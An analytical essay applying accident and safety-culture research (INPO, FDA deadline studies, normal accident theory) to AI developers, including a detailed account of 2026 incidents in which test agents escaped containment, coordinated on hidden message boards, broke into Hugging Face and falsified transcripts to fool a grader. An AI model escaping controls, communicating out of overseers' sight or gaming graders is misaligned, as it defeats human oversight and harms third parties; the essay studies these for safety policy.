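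The damage had developed over years while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting the plant. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NRC inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but had not realized how serious they were. The NRC also considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it had carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. INPO did not publish its ratings of the plant, so the public could judge the NRC's inspections but not INPO's.

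The industry's averages did not show the danger either. Significant events fell from 0.07 per reactor in fiscal 2001 to 0.05 in fiscal 2002, the year workers found the hole. A single event at one of 103 reactors adds only about 0.01 to the average, however close it came to disaster.

The NRC acknowledged that it needed to review its regulatory processes. According to its chapter in the NRC report, INPO began special visits in 2003 to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind, after several such events. INPO also issued principles for a strong safety culture in 2004. These steps probably made a repeat less likely. But they came after the damage, although the industry had already set up a programme in 1998 to deal with ageing reactor materials.

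The failure shows that a plant can have a good reputation and regular inspections, and still have a dangerous fault that nobody understands. One failure in more than two decades doesn't show that INPO's inspections were useless, because we don't know how many other problems they caught. AI inspectors would be more likely to miss such a fault, since they know less about what a dangerous fault looks like.

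### Could AI developers have an INPO?

Two recent proposals for AI resemble INPO in part, but neither combines regular peer inspections, confidential scores and pressure from other chief executives. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, wants US law to make it easier for AI developers to test one another's models, share reports of incidents and near misses, set common standards, and agree to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' safety practices. To encourage developers to take part, they would offer a cap on accident liability like the one the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives the nuclear industry.

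The AI industry already has some parts of a system like INPO's. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to share safety information, though Felstead notes that few details are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, which is probably the closest thing to a peer inspection so far. They tested only the models, whereas INPO's teams also examine managers, training and maintenance.

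The hardest condition to reproduce is the shared fate that Rees's title refers to. Nuclear companies expected an accident at any plant to turn the public and the government against all of them. In 1979 they also mostly served separate areas, so a utility lost few customers by helping another. An AI developer might expect a rival's accident to bring stricter rules for everyone, but it might also expect to win the rival's customers. Encouragingly, INPO's members kept sharing information after some of them began to compete, but by then they had been sharing it for nearly twenty years.

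Laws can make companies share some of the consequences of each other's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson system, if one reactor causes more damage than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the others have to contribute. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But Price-Anderson also caps liability, and companies have less reason to prevent damage they won't have to pay for. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do, and Hausman considers limited liability one reason nuclear plants need strict regulation.

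An AI version of INPO would also need a regulator behind it, as Peach Bottom showed. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the EU market, but these powers are new. The United States has no federal agency that licenses frontier developers, so a US company that disliked its inspectors' findings could leave the group. A nuclear company that left INPO would still be regulated by the NRC. The most careless AI developer may also be the least willing to join.

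AI inspection has only some of the common standards it would need. INPO judges every plant against written objectives in 15 areas, and most of its inspectors have seen many similar plants. Inspectors of AI companies could do the same for computer security, but not yet for a model's hidden abilities. Kroll and colleagues describe today's auditing and documentation of models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and a new inspection body could easily add to them. INPO also watches crews handle simulated emergencies, which is a better starting point for AI inspection than reviewing paperwork. Inspectors could stage an AI agent's escape and time how long staff take to notice and stop it.

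Competition law is another obstacle. If inspectors from rival companies told a developer to delay a model, a court might treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. Felstead proposes legislation and official guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation. A body that had its own staff and didn't pass one company's plans to another would have less of this problem than a group of rivals, and could protect trade secrets more easily.

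The founders of a similar body for AI would have to decide how much to keep secret. Confidentiality may make staff more honest with inspectors, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether INPO's scores predict serious trouble. The AI body could give its scores to the regulator immediately and publish them after a few years, so that researchers could compare them with what happened next.

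## Schedule pressure and the timing of AI releases

The companies that bought US nuclear plants earned more by keeping them running, yet the plants' measured safety record did not get worse. That result is some evidence against one of the most common claims in accident research, that production pressure causes accidents. The claim matters for AI because developers race to release new models, and every extra week of testing delays a release. Researchers have tested it better than most claims about organizations, mainly because governments record when they approve each drug and what happens to patients afterwards.

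### Two disasters under pressure

NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch several times when engineers at Morton Thiokol asked for another delay. Barkett and colleagues, following Vaughan, write that the managers who refused sincerely believed the launch was safe. If so, the threat of punishment for taking risks would have done little good, because the managers didn't think they were taking any.

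Competition led Boeing to update the 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The FAA could also certify the result as a variant of an existing aircraft, which spared airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. During development, Boeing gave the new software more control over the aircraft's nose, judging each change acceptable. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed regulators to the software's good record in a military tanker. The version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell the pilots.

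Schedule pressure clearly influenced decisions about both Challenger and the 737 MAX, but we can't tell from these cases how often such pressure is harmless. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, many of them under similar pressure. Boeing had updated the 737 twice before the MAX. The second update was also made to compete with Airbus, and that version has a good safety record.

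Looking only at disasters can make harmless schedule pressure look dangerous. Suppose an industry runs 400 projects and rushes 300 of them, and 1% of both the rushed and the unrushed projects end in disaster. Investigators will find that three of the four disasters happened to rushed projects, although rushing made no difference.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023), but that review doesn't solve this problem. It is qualitative, so it can't show how much accepting departures from safety rules raises the accident rate.

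### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. A law passed that year let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, it had to review nine out of ten applications within six months for priority drugs, which promised a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months (later 10) for the rest. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

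*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay et al., 2011) studied the approval dates of 1,034 drugs. Under the new law, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month of review as in its fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in its eighth. Before the law, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. When the standard deadline moved from 12 months to 10, the cluster of approvals moved with it. The deadlines therefore affected when reviewers made their decisions.

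It is harder to say whether the deadlines also made the decisions worse. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, published the first results on safety with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in 2008. They reported severe safety problems for 14% of drugs approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if the FDA later gave it a black-box warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, or if it left the market for safety reasons.

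The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted the study had missed four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed some too.

Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings can change them considerably. The corrected rate near a deadline is three times the rate at other times, down from nearly five times in the first figures. With so few drugs, a rough 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.4 to 6.5.

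Carpenter's later study covered drugs approved up to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and its priority status. For a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times higher than for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times higher. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because hurried reviewers cut short the final discussions about labelling and how to manage a drug's risks. If so, the deadline may lead them to approve useful drugs with the wrong dose or too few warnings more than it leads them to approve bad drugs.

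In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the finding, arguing that the later study left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and more variables, they found that the link between time constraints and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist with his agency's record to defend, but that doesn't make him wrong. One possible confounder is that reviewers approve the simple drugs early, which leaves more of the difficult ones for the final weeks.

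A separate analysis of newly approved medicines supports Carpenter on the main point. Safety problems after approval were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). But the drugs with the shortest reviews had fewer problems than the rest, presumably because reviewers can finish straightforward applications quickly. Any danger therefore comes from having to finish a difficult review by a fixed date, not from a short review in itself.

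### The December rush

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of US drug approvals since 1980 came in December, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. In their sample from Europe and Asia, the share was 21%. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but neither holiday had this effect elsewhere. No formal deadline explains this pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

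In both Europe and the United States, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The European result is statistically strong, while the American one just misses the usual threshold for significance with all the controls included. For drugs approved in the last ten days of a month, the difference was about as large in the United States but only around 8% in Europe.

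This study answers the objection about difficult drugs better. Drugs approved in December had not been under review for unusually long and were no more novel than others. Companies weren't aiming for a careless December review either, since applications due for a decision that month had no more problems than the rest. When an unusually large share of a year's approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month had even more reported adverse effects, as one would expect if overworked reviewers were missing problems.

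The outcome measure, reports of adverse effects, is weaker than a black-box warning because anyone can file a report, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the effect. Popular drugs also get more reports because more people take them, although adjusting for market size in the United States did not change the result. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure starts from about 18,500 extra reports a year, 7.6% of which would be deaths, and assumes that better reviews would have prevented all of those deaths. Cohen and colleagues note that they could not count the patients who benefited. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm.

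The drug reviewers had no competitors and no shares in the companies, but they still rushed to approve drugs instead of rejecting them or waiting. Cohen and colleagues suggest they did so because everyone can see an approval, while its harms may take years to appear and nobody sees the harm that a rejection prevented. Moving release decisions from AI companies to a government agency would therefore not remove schedule pressure, especially if politicians judged the agency by how many models it cleared.

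### Profits and earnings targets

Financial targets can also create pressure. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel (2017) found that US companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher workplace injury rates than companies that missed the forecasts or beat them comfortably. Low profits alone don't explain this pattern, because injuries should then have fallen steadily as profits rose instead of peaking around the target. The companies that met or just beat forecasts also seemed to have increased workloads and cut discretionary spending, which would explain both the profits and the injuries.

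Nancy Rose (1990) studied three decades of data on US airlines and found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly if they were small. This is weaker evidence about pressure, because bad management could make an airline both unprofitable and unsafe.

Other evidence points the other way. US airlines faced much fiercer competition after Congress deregulated them in 1978, yet flying kept getting safer. Many other things were improving at the time, so competition may have slowed that progress without stopping it. The sale of the nuclear plants is a better test because it had a comparison group. The effect of pressure may depend on whether haste is profitable. Hurrying past a fault is unprofitable if the fault soon shuts down the reactor, but a company that ships a product with a hidden flaw may not lose money from it until much later, if ever.

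Most of the injuries Caskey and Ozel counted were everyday ones. Such injuries are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, as they were at Texas City.

### How long AI developers test, and when they wait

The best-known evidence about testing times at AI developers is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, when they had once had months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both accounts may be true, and the number of days doesn't measure how thorough the testing was. Automated tests can put more questions to a model in an afternoon than a team of people could in a month, but they may not help testers think of dangers that no test covers.

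Former AI company staff also describe standards slipping over successive releases in which nothing visibly went wrong. Barkett and colleagues propose to collect these accounts and compare their dates with those of releases and policy changes. This would be worth doing, although people who resign over safety are more likely than their former colleagues to think it was neglected.

Developers put caution ahead of speed several times in 2026. OpenAI paused some training in August and again in September. Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on.

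So developers in a race can stop, but even organizations under pressure usually stop after something has gone badly wrong. NASA didn't fly the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX for well over a year. OpenAI's two pauses also followed incidents in which its agents had got past the limits set for them. The pauses show that the company responds to a visible failure, whereas normalization of deviance concerns how people respond to warnings before anything has failed.

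The shelved release is better evidence, because OpenAI seems to have acted on its own test results before the public had the model. It is still a single decision, and like the Challenger launch, it became known because of how it ended. Outsiders are much less likely to hear of a model that a company released on time despite similar doubts. The pauses and the shelved release can disprove the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety concerns, but they can't show how often it does.

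### From drug reviews to model releases

Of all these studies, the research on drug deadlines comes closest to an AI developer's situation. In both cases, experts have limited time to look for hidden dangers before a product reaches the public, and they weigh a launch that everyone will notice against harms that may appear much later. The suspected mechanism could also apply to AI. The equivalent of a drug's dose and warnings would be decisions about who may use the model, which tools it can operate and what the company will monitor. A developer is likely to settle these last, so they may suffer most when testing overruns.

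A lack of time may hurt AI testers more than it hurts drug reviewers. By the time the FDA sees an application, the company has usually spent years on clinical trials, and the reviewers examine existing results. AI testers have to produce much of the evidence themselves, so having less time also leaves them with less evidence to examine. Their employer also usually wants the launch, while the FDA is independent of the companies it regulates.

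The FDA's deadlines were set by law and carried a financial penalty, but an AI developer can usually move a launch that it scheduled itself. A rival's launch may put as much pressure on a developer as a statutory deadline would, or executives may exaggerate the threat, and the drug studies can't show which is true.

The research on drugs also provides little evidence about catastrophes. A black-box warning usually comes after some patients have suffered harm, and it protects later ones. A similar warning would not help against an AI model that does irreversible damage in its first week, or whose weights anyone can download and keep. The research gives fair reason to suspect that a fixed launch date makes AI developers miss some faults they could have found, but it provides no estimate of how many of those faults could lead to a disaster.

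Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies for the year-end rush. A regulator could limit the number of drugs it approves in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven months, or it could put drugs approved just before a holiday into a "holding tank" for another look in January. An AI developer could adapt the second idea by releasing a model to a small group on the planned date and having a second team review the decision before everyone else gets access. Cohen and colleagues did not test either remedy, but the main drawback of the second for a developer would be a delay of a few weeks.

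### What release records could show

To test the claim directly on AI models, researchers would need data on every release, including the ones that went well. The data would have to show when testers received the final version of the model, how many people and how much computing power they had, when managers fixed the launch date, and whether anyone moved it. Researchers could then count the serious problems found in, say, the six months after release. They should use the same period for every model because faults have had more time to appear in older products. For drugs, the first safety problem typically appears about four years after approval.

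Simply comparing testing days with later problems would probably mislead. Developers are likely to test their most capable models for longest, and those models can also do the most harm, so long testing might appear to cause problems. A minor update may need only a few days of testing and cause no trouble, like the drugs with short reviews. Hundreds of millions of users will also find more of a model's faults than a few users would. And if testers find something alarming and ask for more time, the model will be tested for longer and may well have more trouble later.

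The best way to avoid these problems is to look for schedule changes that had nothing to do with the model, similar to the change in the FDA's deadline from 12 months to 10. A developer might bring a launch forward by three weeks because of a conference or a competitor's launch announcement. Researchers could compare such releases with others by the same company whose dates did not move. However, managers might agree to an earlier date only when they were already confident in the model, which would make hurrying look safer than it is.

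There are also few releases to study. If 15% of hurried releases and 5% of unhurried ones later had a serious problem, as in the corrected drug figures, researchers would need about 140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten developers that each released four models a year would take seven years to produce those 280 releases, even if exactly half were hurried. By then, both the models and the tests would be very different.

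A developer could measure the effect of schedule pressure on a single model by continuing to test it after release. Suppose a company releases a model after 15 days of testing, but its testers continue until day 60 and record when they find each serious fault. Releasing early made little difference if they find nine faults by day 15 and one more by day 60, but the company released the model much too soon if they find four by day 15 and another six by day 60. The testers shouldn't see users' complaints before day 60, or they will find faults that they would otherwise have missed. This method measures the effect of the schedule but not how safe the model is, because longer testing won't reveal faults that nobody on the team can recognize.

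## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 can and cannot show

Testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Writers soon cited the incident as proof of different theories of accidents. Catastrophes are too rare to test those theories directly, so people are tempted to use a well-documented near miss instead.

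### Who noticed, and when

Almost everything known about how OpenAI's staff responded comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. The three researchers, from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their investigation did not cover the earlier warnings from training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Apart from advisers that OpenAI hired, nobody outside the company has published a check of OpenAI's account of these.

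During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving messages for one another. Late that month, an OpenAI team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cyberattack test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop.

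On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service they shared. Responders found that agents had taken control of it, so they took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents had internet access and a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

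Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the first sighting in May.

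OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and expected it to hold. It had also deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do. It already used software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make the software better at catching this kind of behaviour. An alert also might not have been enough, since the staff on call got one on 27 June and let the run continue.

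OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what happened at NASA before Challenger. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI also moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. Analysts there may spot problems sooner but find it harder to object to their colleagues' plans.

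### Three explanations of the same eight weeks

A follower of Perrow would call this a normal accident and point to how small problems combined. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents were supposed to be separate, but they all depended on one service, which is the kind of hidden connection Perrow warned about.

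Perrow's condition that everyone was trying very hard to be safe is harder to meet, because people had seen warnings and let the work continue. The coupling also looks loose. According to WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, OpenAI's presentation at a conference in August showed that the attack was slow enough for people to stop. Staff had days in which they could have intervened if they had known what to look for.

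A supporter of high-reliability theory would instead point to missing habits. Staff who were preoccupied with failure would have treated the June alert as a sign that containment was breaking down. If they had also been reluctant to simplify, they would have asked what the agents were trying to do as well as how they got into the shared service. Nobody had an up-to-date picture of the whole operation, because what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders handling the crash in July.

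But reliable organizations also let some runs continue after an alert. Suppose (the figures are invented) that on-call staff see 100 unusual alerts from tests in a year and let 95 of the runs continue, and that 94 of those cause no harm. Anyone who studies only the harmful run will find the staff's judgment careless, even though it was right in the other 94 cases. To judge the decision of 27 June, one would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

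The third explanation is normalization of deviance. Agents reached the internet in May without visible damage, so the alert in June looked less alarming, and testing restarted two days after the discovery of a serious compromise in July. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a dispute from February, when safety experts claimed that OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own policy required for a new model. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this ability had not been demonstrated. A critic could see this reply as loosening the rule through interpretation, though OpenAI can say that it read the rule correctly.

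This explanation also has a gap, because people can't get used to a departure they don't know about, and OpenAI's leaders reportedly didn't know about the message board. Only the staff on call in June clearly recognized the behaviour and accepted it, and we don't know why. They may have seen such behaviour before or thought the test was still contained. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for this kind of drift exists only after the failure it predicts.

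All three explanations rely on the same few facts. The alert of 27 June could be a confusing signal, a neglected near miss or a departure that staff had come to accept. Interviews with the people on call would help to show which reading is right. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents and to be able to interview staff, a request it made in July.

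### Forecasts that would have counted as a test

An event favours one theory over another only if the first theory made the event more likely than the second did. Suppose someone thought that exactly one of the three accounts was right and gave each a probability of one third. If each account implied an 80% chance of an escape during 2026, the July incident would not change those probabilities. If one account implied an 80% chance and the other two implied 20% each, the probability of the first account would rise to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or two thirds.

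Supporters of each account would therefore have had to commit themselves beforehand to something that the others did not also predict.

| Account | Forecast to publish in advance | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident theory | More complex and tightly coupled test set-ups have more escapes, mostly through combinations of small faults | Simple set-ups have just as many, or most escapes have a single cause |
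| High-reliability theory | Developers whose staff investigate more odd signals have fewer serious escapes for the same amount of testing | Developers with these habits do no better |
| Normalization of deviance | Staff let more alerts pass during quiet months, and escapes come through departures they had accepted | Staff stay equally strict, or escapes come through faults nobody had seen |

Analysts would also have had to rate the set-ups and the developers before they knew the results. Otherwise they could decide after an escape that the system had been tightly coupled or that the company had been careless.

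Some people did foresee problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 that simulated a loss of control at an AI developer. The exercises suggested that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do, which fairly describes OpenAI a year later. But slow monitoring would be dangerous under most theories of accidents, so this finding does little to distinguish between them.

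The Stack relays a more specific warning, first reported by the Financial Times. After earlier tests in which models escaped and attempted real damage, OpenAI had reportedly been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. This is much closer to a successful prediction, but it came from observing models rather than from a theory about the organization. It therefore supports testing models and acting on the results more than any of the three accounts.

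### Other escapes and the missing denominator

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations in misconfigured tests going back to April. Mogull's *Downwind of the Labs* (2026) attributes Meta's case to a misconfiguration at an outside testing firm. If a single wrong setting was enough to cause each of these incidents, they look more like Perrow's component failures than like normal accidents.

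Anthropic's breaches had happened months before the public heard of them, and companies had more reason to search their records after July. Because a company that searches harder will find more incidents, the timing of these disclosures doesn't mean that escapes suddenly became common in the summer.

Shared contractors make the count harder to interpret. When one contractor tests models for several developers, a single mistake in its set-up can produce an incident at each of them. Counting those incidents as independent evidence about the developers would be wrong, because they all result from one fault at the contractor. Mogull does not name the firm in Meta's case. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, as separate from the attack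 on Hugging Face.

The best public list, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same kind of problem. It covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that developers had shared with it, two came anonymously from companies, and 24 came from public documents. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's larger share is more likely due to it publishing more detail than to its models misbehaving more, so ranking companies by this list would penalize the most open one.

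METR also left out most of the more than 100 cases of cheating it had found in its own tests, keeping only those that seemed most interesting. It warns that companies may have missed or concealed much worse incidents. To turn any such list into a rate, researchers would need to know how many tests each company ran, for how long, with which models, and how closely anyone was watching.

The July incident has a rough denominator, but it's difficult to use. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Assuming there were 30,000 agents, about 2.3% took part. But the 700 did not fail independently, because agents recruited one another and shared what they found, so for estimating how often such attacks happen, they are closer to one event than to 700.

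### From near misses to catastrophes

Even without a control group, a single incident can refute a claim that something is safe. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment its agents escaped from, so passing such a test does not guarantee containment. The incident also showed that a leading developer could see warning signs and take weeks to understand them.

Using near misses to estimate the risk of a catastrophe is much harder. The usual method multiplies the number of near misses by the chance that each becomes a disaster. Suppose AI companies have 20 serious escapes a year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 2%. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the risk is 0.02%. Nearly all the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe.

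The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can estimate that number for reactors because engineers know which other safety systems would have to fail and roughly how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. One person might think the July agents needed only slightly greater abilities to do enormous damage, another might list a dozen further barriers, and nobody can tell from the incident reports which of them is right.

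The feared event, an AI system that people cannot stop, may also differ in kind from the near misses. The July agents were conspicuous. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered belonged to failed attempts. A system that people could not stop would more likely work quietly over a long period. As with injuries at BP's Texas City refinery, reducing visible accidents might do little to prevent the dangerous kind. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

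Fixing what monitors catch could make the record harder to interpret. If developers train models to avoid the behaviour that led to past alerts, later alerts may become rarer because the models misbehave less, or because the remaining misbehaviour is the kind that monitors miss. The count of near misses would fall in either case, so it could not show which had happened.

Conclusions drawn from near misses can also become out of date quickly. METR had found that none of its 44 cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents in the July incident had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, to deceive an automated grader. But investigators count near misses by reading such records, and this was the first sign that they might not always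 be able to trust them.

### When a model recognizes a test

Most of these incidents happened during tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. People usually worry that it will behave better. Suppose a developer sees misbehaviour in ten of 1,000 tests, a rate of 1%. If the model recognized 900 of the tests and behaved well in all of them, the ten failures happened in the other 100, and the expected rate when the model detects no sign of a test is 10%.

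In July the agents behaved worse because of what they inferred about the test. Some had found a published description of it, and in their written reasoning they repeatedly tried to work out how they would be graded. Most already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they expected a stricter check, which OpenAI had not included. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, so adding a margin to the results is not enough to correct for this.

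OpenAI's follow-up test showed that a model's tendency to break into the computer systems around it depends heavily on the setting. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This result is reassuring about the product, but it also comes from a test, which the model may have recognized as one. And if customers gave the model 100 times as many such tasks as testers did, a 100-fold reduction would still leave about the same number of break-ins.

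The figure also makes it hard to compare incidents across companies. A developer that tests its models with all the usual safeguards on may report far fewer escapes than one that switches them off to see what its models can do, even if the second developer knows much more about the danger.

### A failure foretold or a fault to fix

Some commentators think that accident theorists anticipated the AI agent incidents of 2026. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) argues that failures are inevitable in systems this complicated, but rejects Perrow's advice to redesign or abandon them. It recommends learning from accidents that do little damage and are easy to understand. Its example is the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the early internet. Experts announced a central emergency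 response team five weeks later, although building an international network of such teams took until about 2005. The example shows that an accident can lead to useful institutions, but this approach depends on the first accident being mild, which normal accident theory gives no reason to expect.

Mogull compares the escapes to industrial accidents because Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests, much as a town has no contract with a nearby chemical plant. He expects governments to regulate AI developers if they can't show that they have control. His argument is about who bears the harm, so it would hold whichever theory explains the accident.

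Others see faults that ordinary engineering can correct. Recorded Future, which sells security services, says the agents mostly used familiar methods and that the missing controls were strict network isolation, separate credentials and automatic shutdown. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar calls the incident more a systems problem than a problem with the models' goals. One expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know OpenAI's set-up in detail. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to talk of an AI "going rogue", because people decided to switch off the safeguards.

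These critics are probably right that better isolation would have stopped this attack. But investigators can nearly always find a missing control afterwards, and engineers have to know which one to add before the next incident. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security alone will be enough as agents become more capable. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on the warnings staff missed, which better isolation would not have helped them understand.

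OpenAI's agents got past their limits again in September, and the company paused more of its work. Someone who blames engineering can say that OpenAI found another fault and will repair it, while someone who blames the organization or the system's complexity can say that repairs keep exposing new faults. If the engineering explanation is right, serious escapes should become rarer for a given amount of testing, even as the models improve, but outsiders can't check this until developers publish how much testing they do.

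## Adopting safety practices before they are proven

Regulators and AI developers can't wait for complete testing records before they choose safety practices. Doctors have argued for decades about when to adopt a practice that nobody has tested properly. Davidoff (2011), in *Systems of service*, calls the two sides snails and evangelists. Snails want to know that a new measure is safe and effective before anyone relies on it, while evangelists would rather start using it and learn from experience.

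### Reasons to act now

If AI developers run some risk of catastrophe every year, that risk continues while researchers collect evidence about a safety practice, and a practice that works can't reduce the risk until developers adopt it. But this is a reason to adopt an untested practice only if the practice is likely to do more good than harm.

Governments may also never get the evidence unless they demand it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that companies hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on how it had happened. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because a company can lose a lawsuit over an engineer's worried email. If a government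 waits for evidence before requiring records, companies may never write the documents that would contain it.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but not process rules, because process rules can supply the missing information. They list 15 goals for process rules, including a register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

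This argument is convincing for rules that make companies disclose information, but weaker for other process rules. For example, a compulsory course on safety culture regulates how developers work, but a regulator might learn only who attended. Casper and colleagues answer the objections that their rules would burden companies and lead to overreach, but they don't discuss whether the rules could create false assurance.

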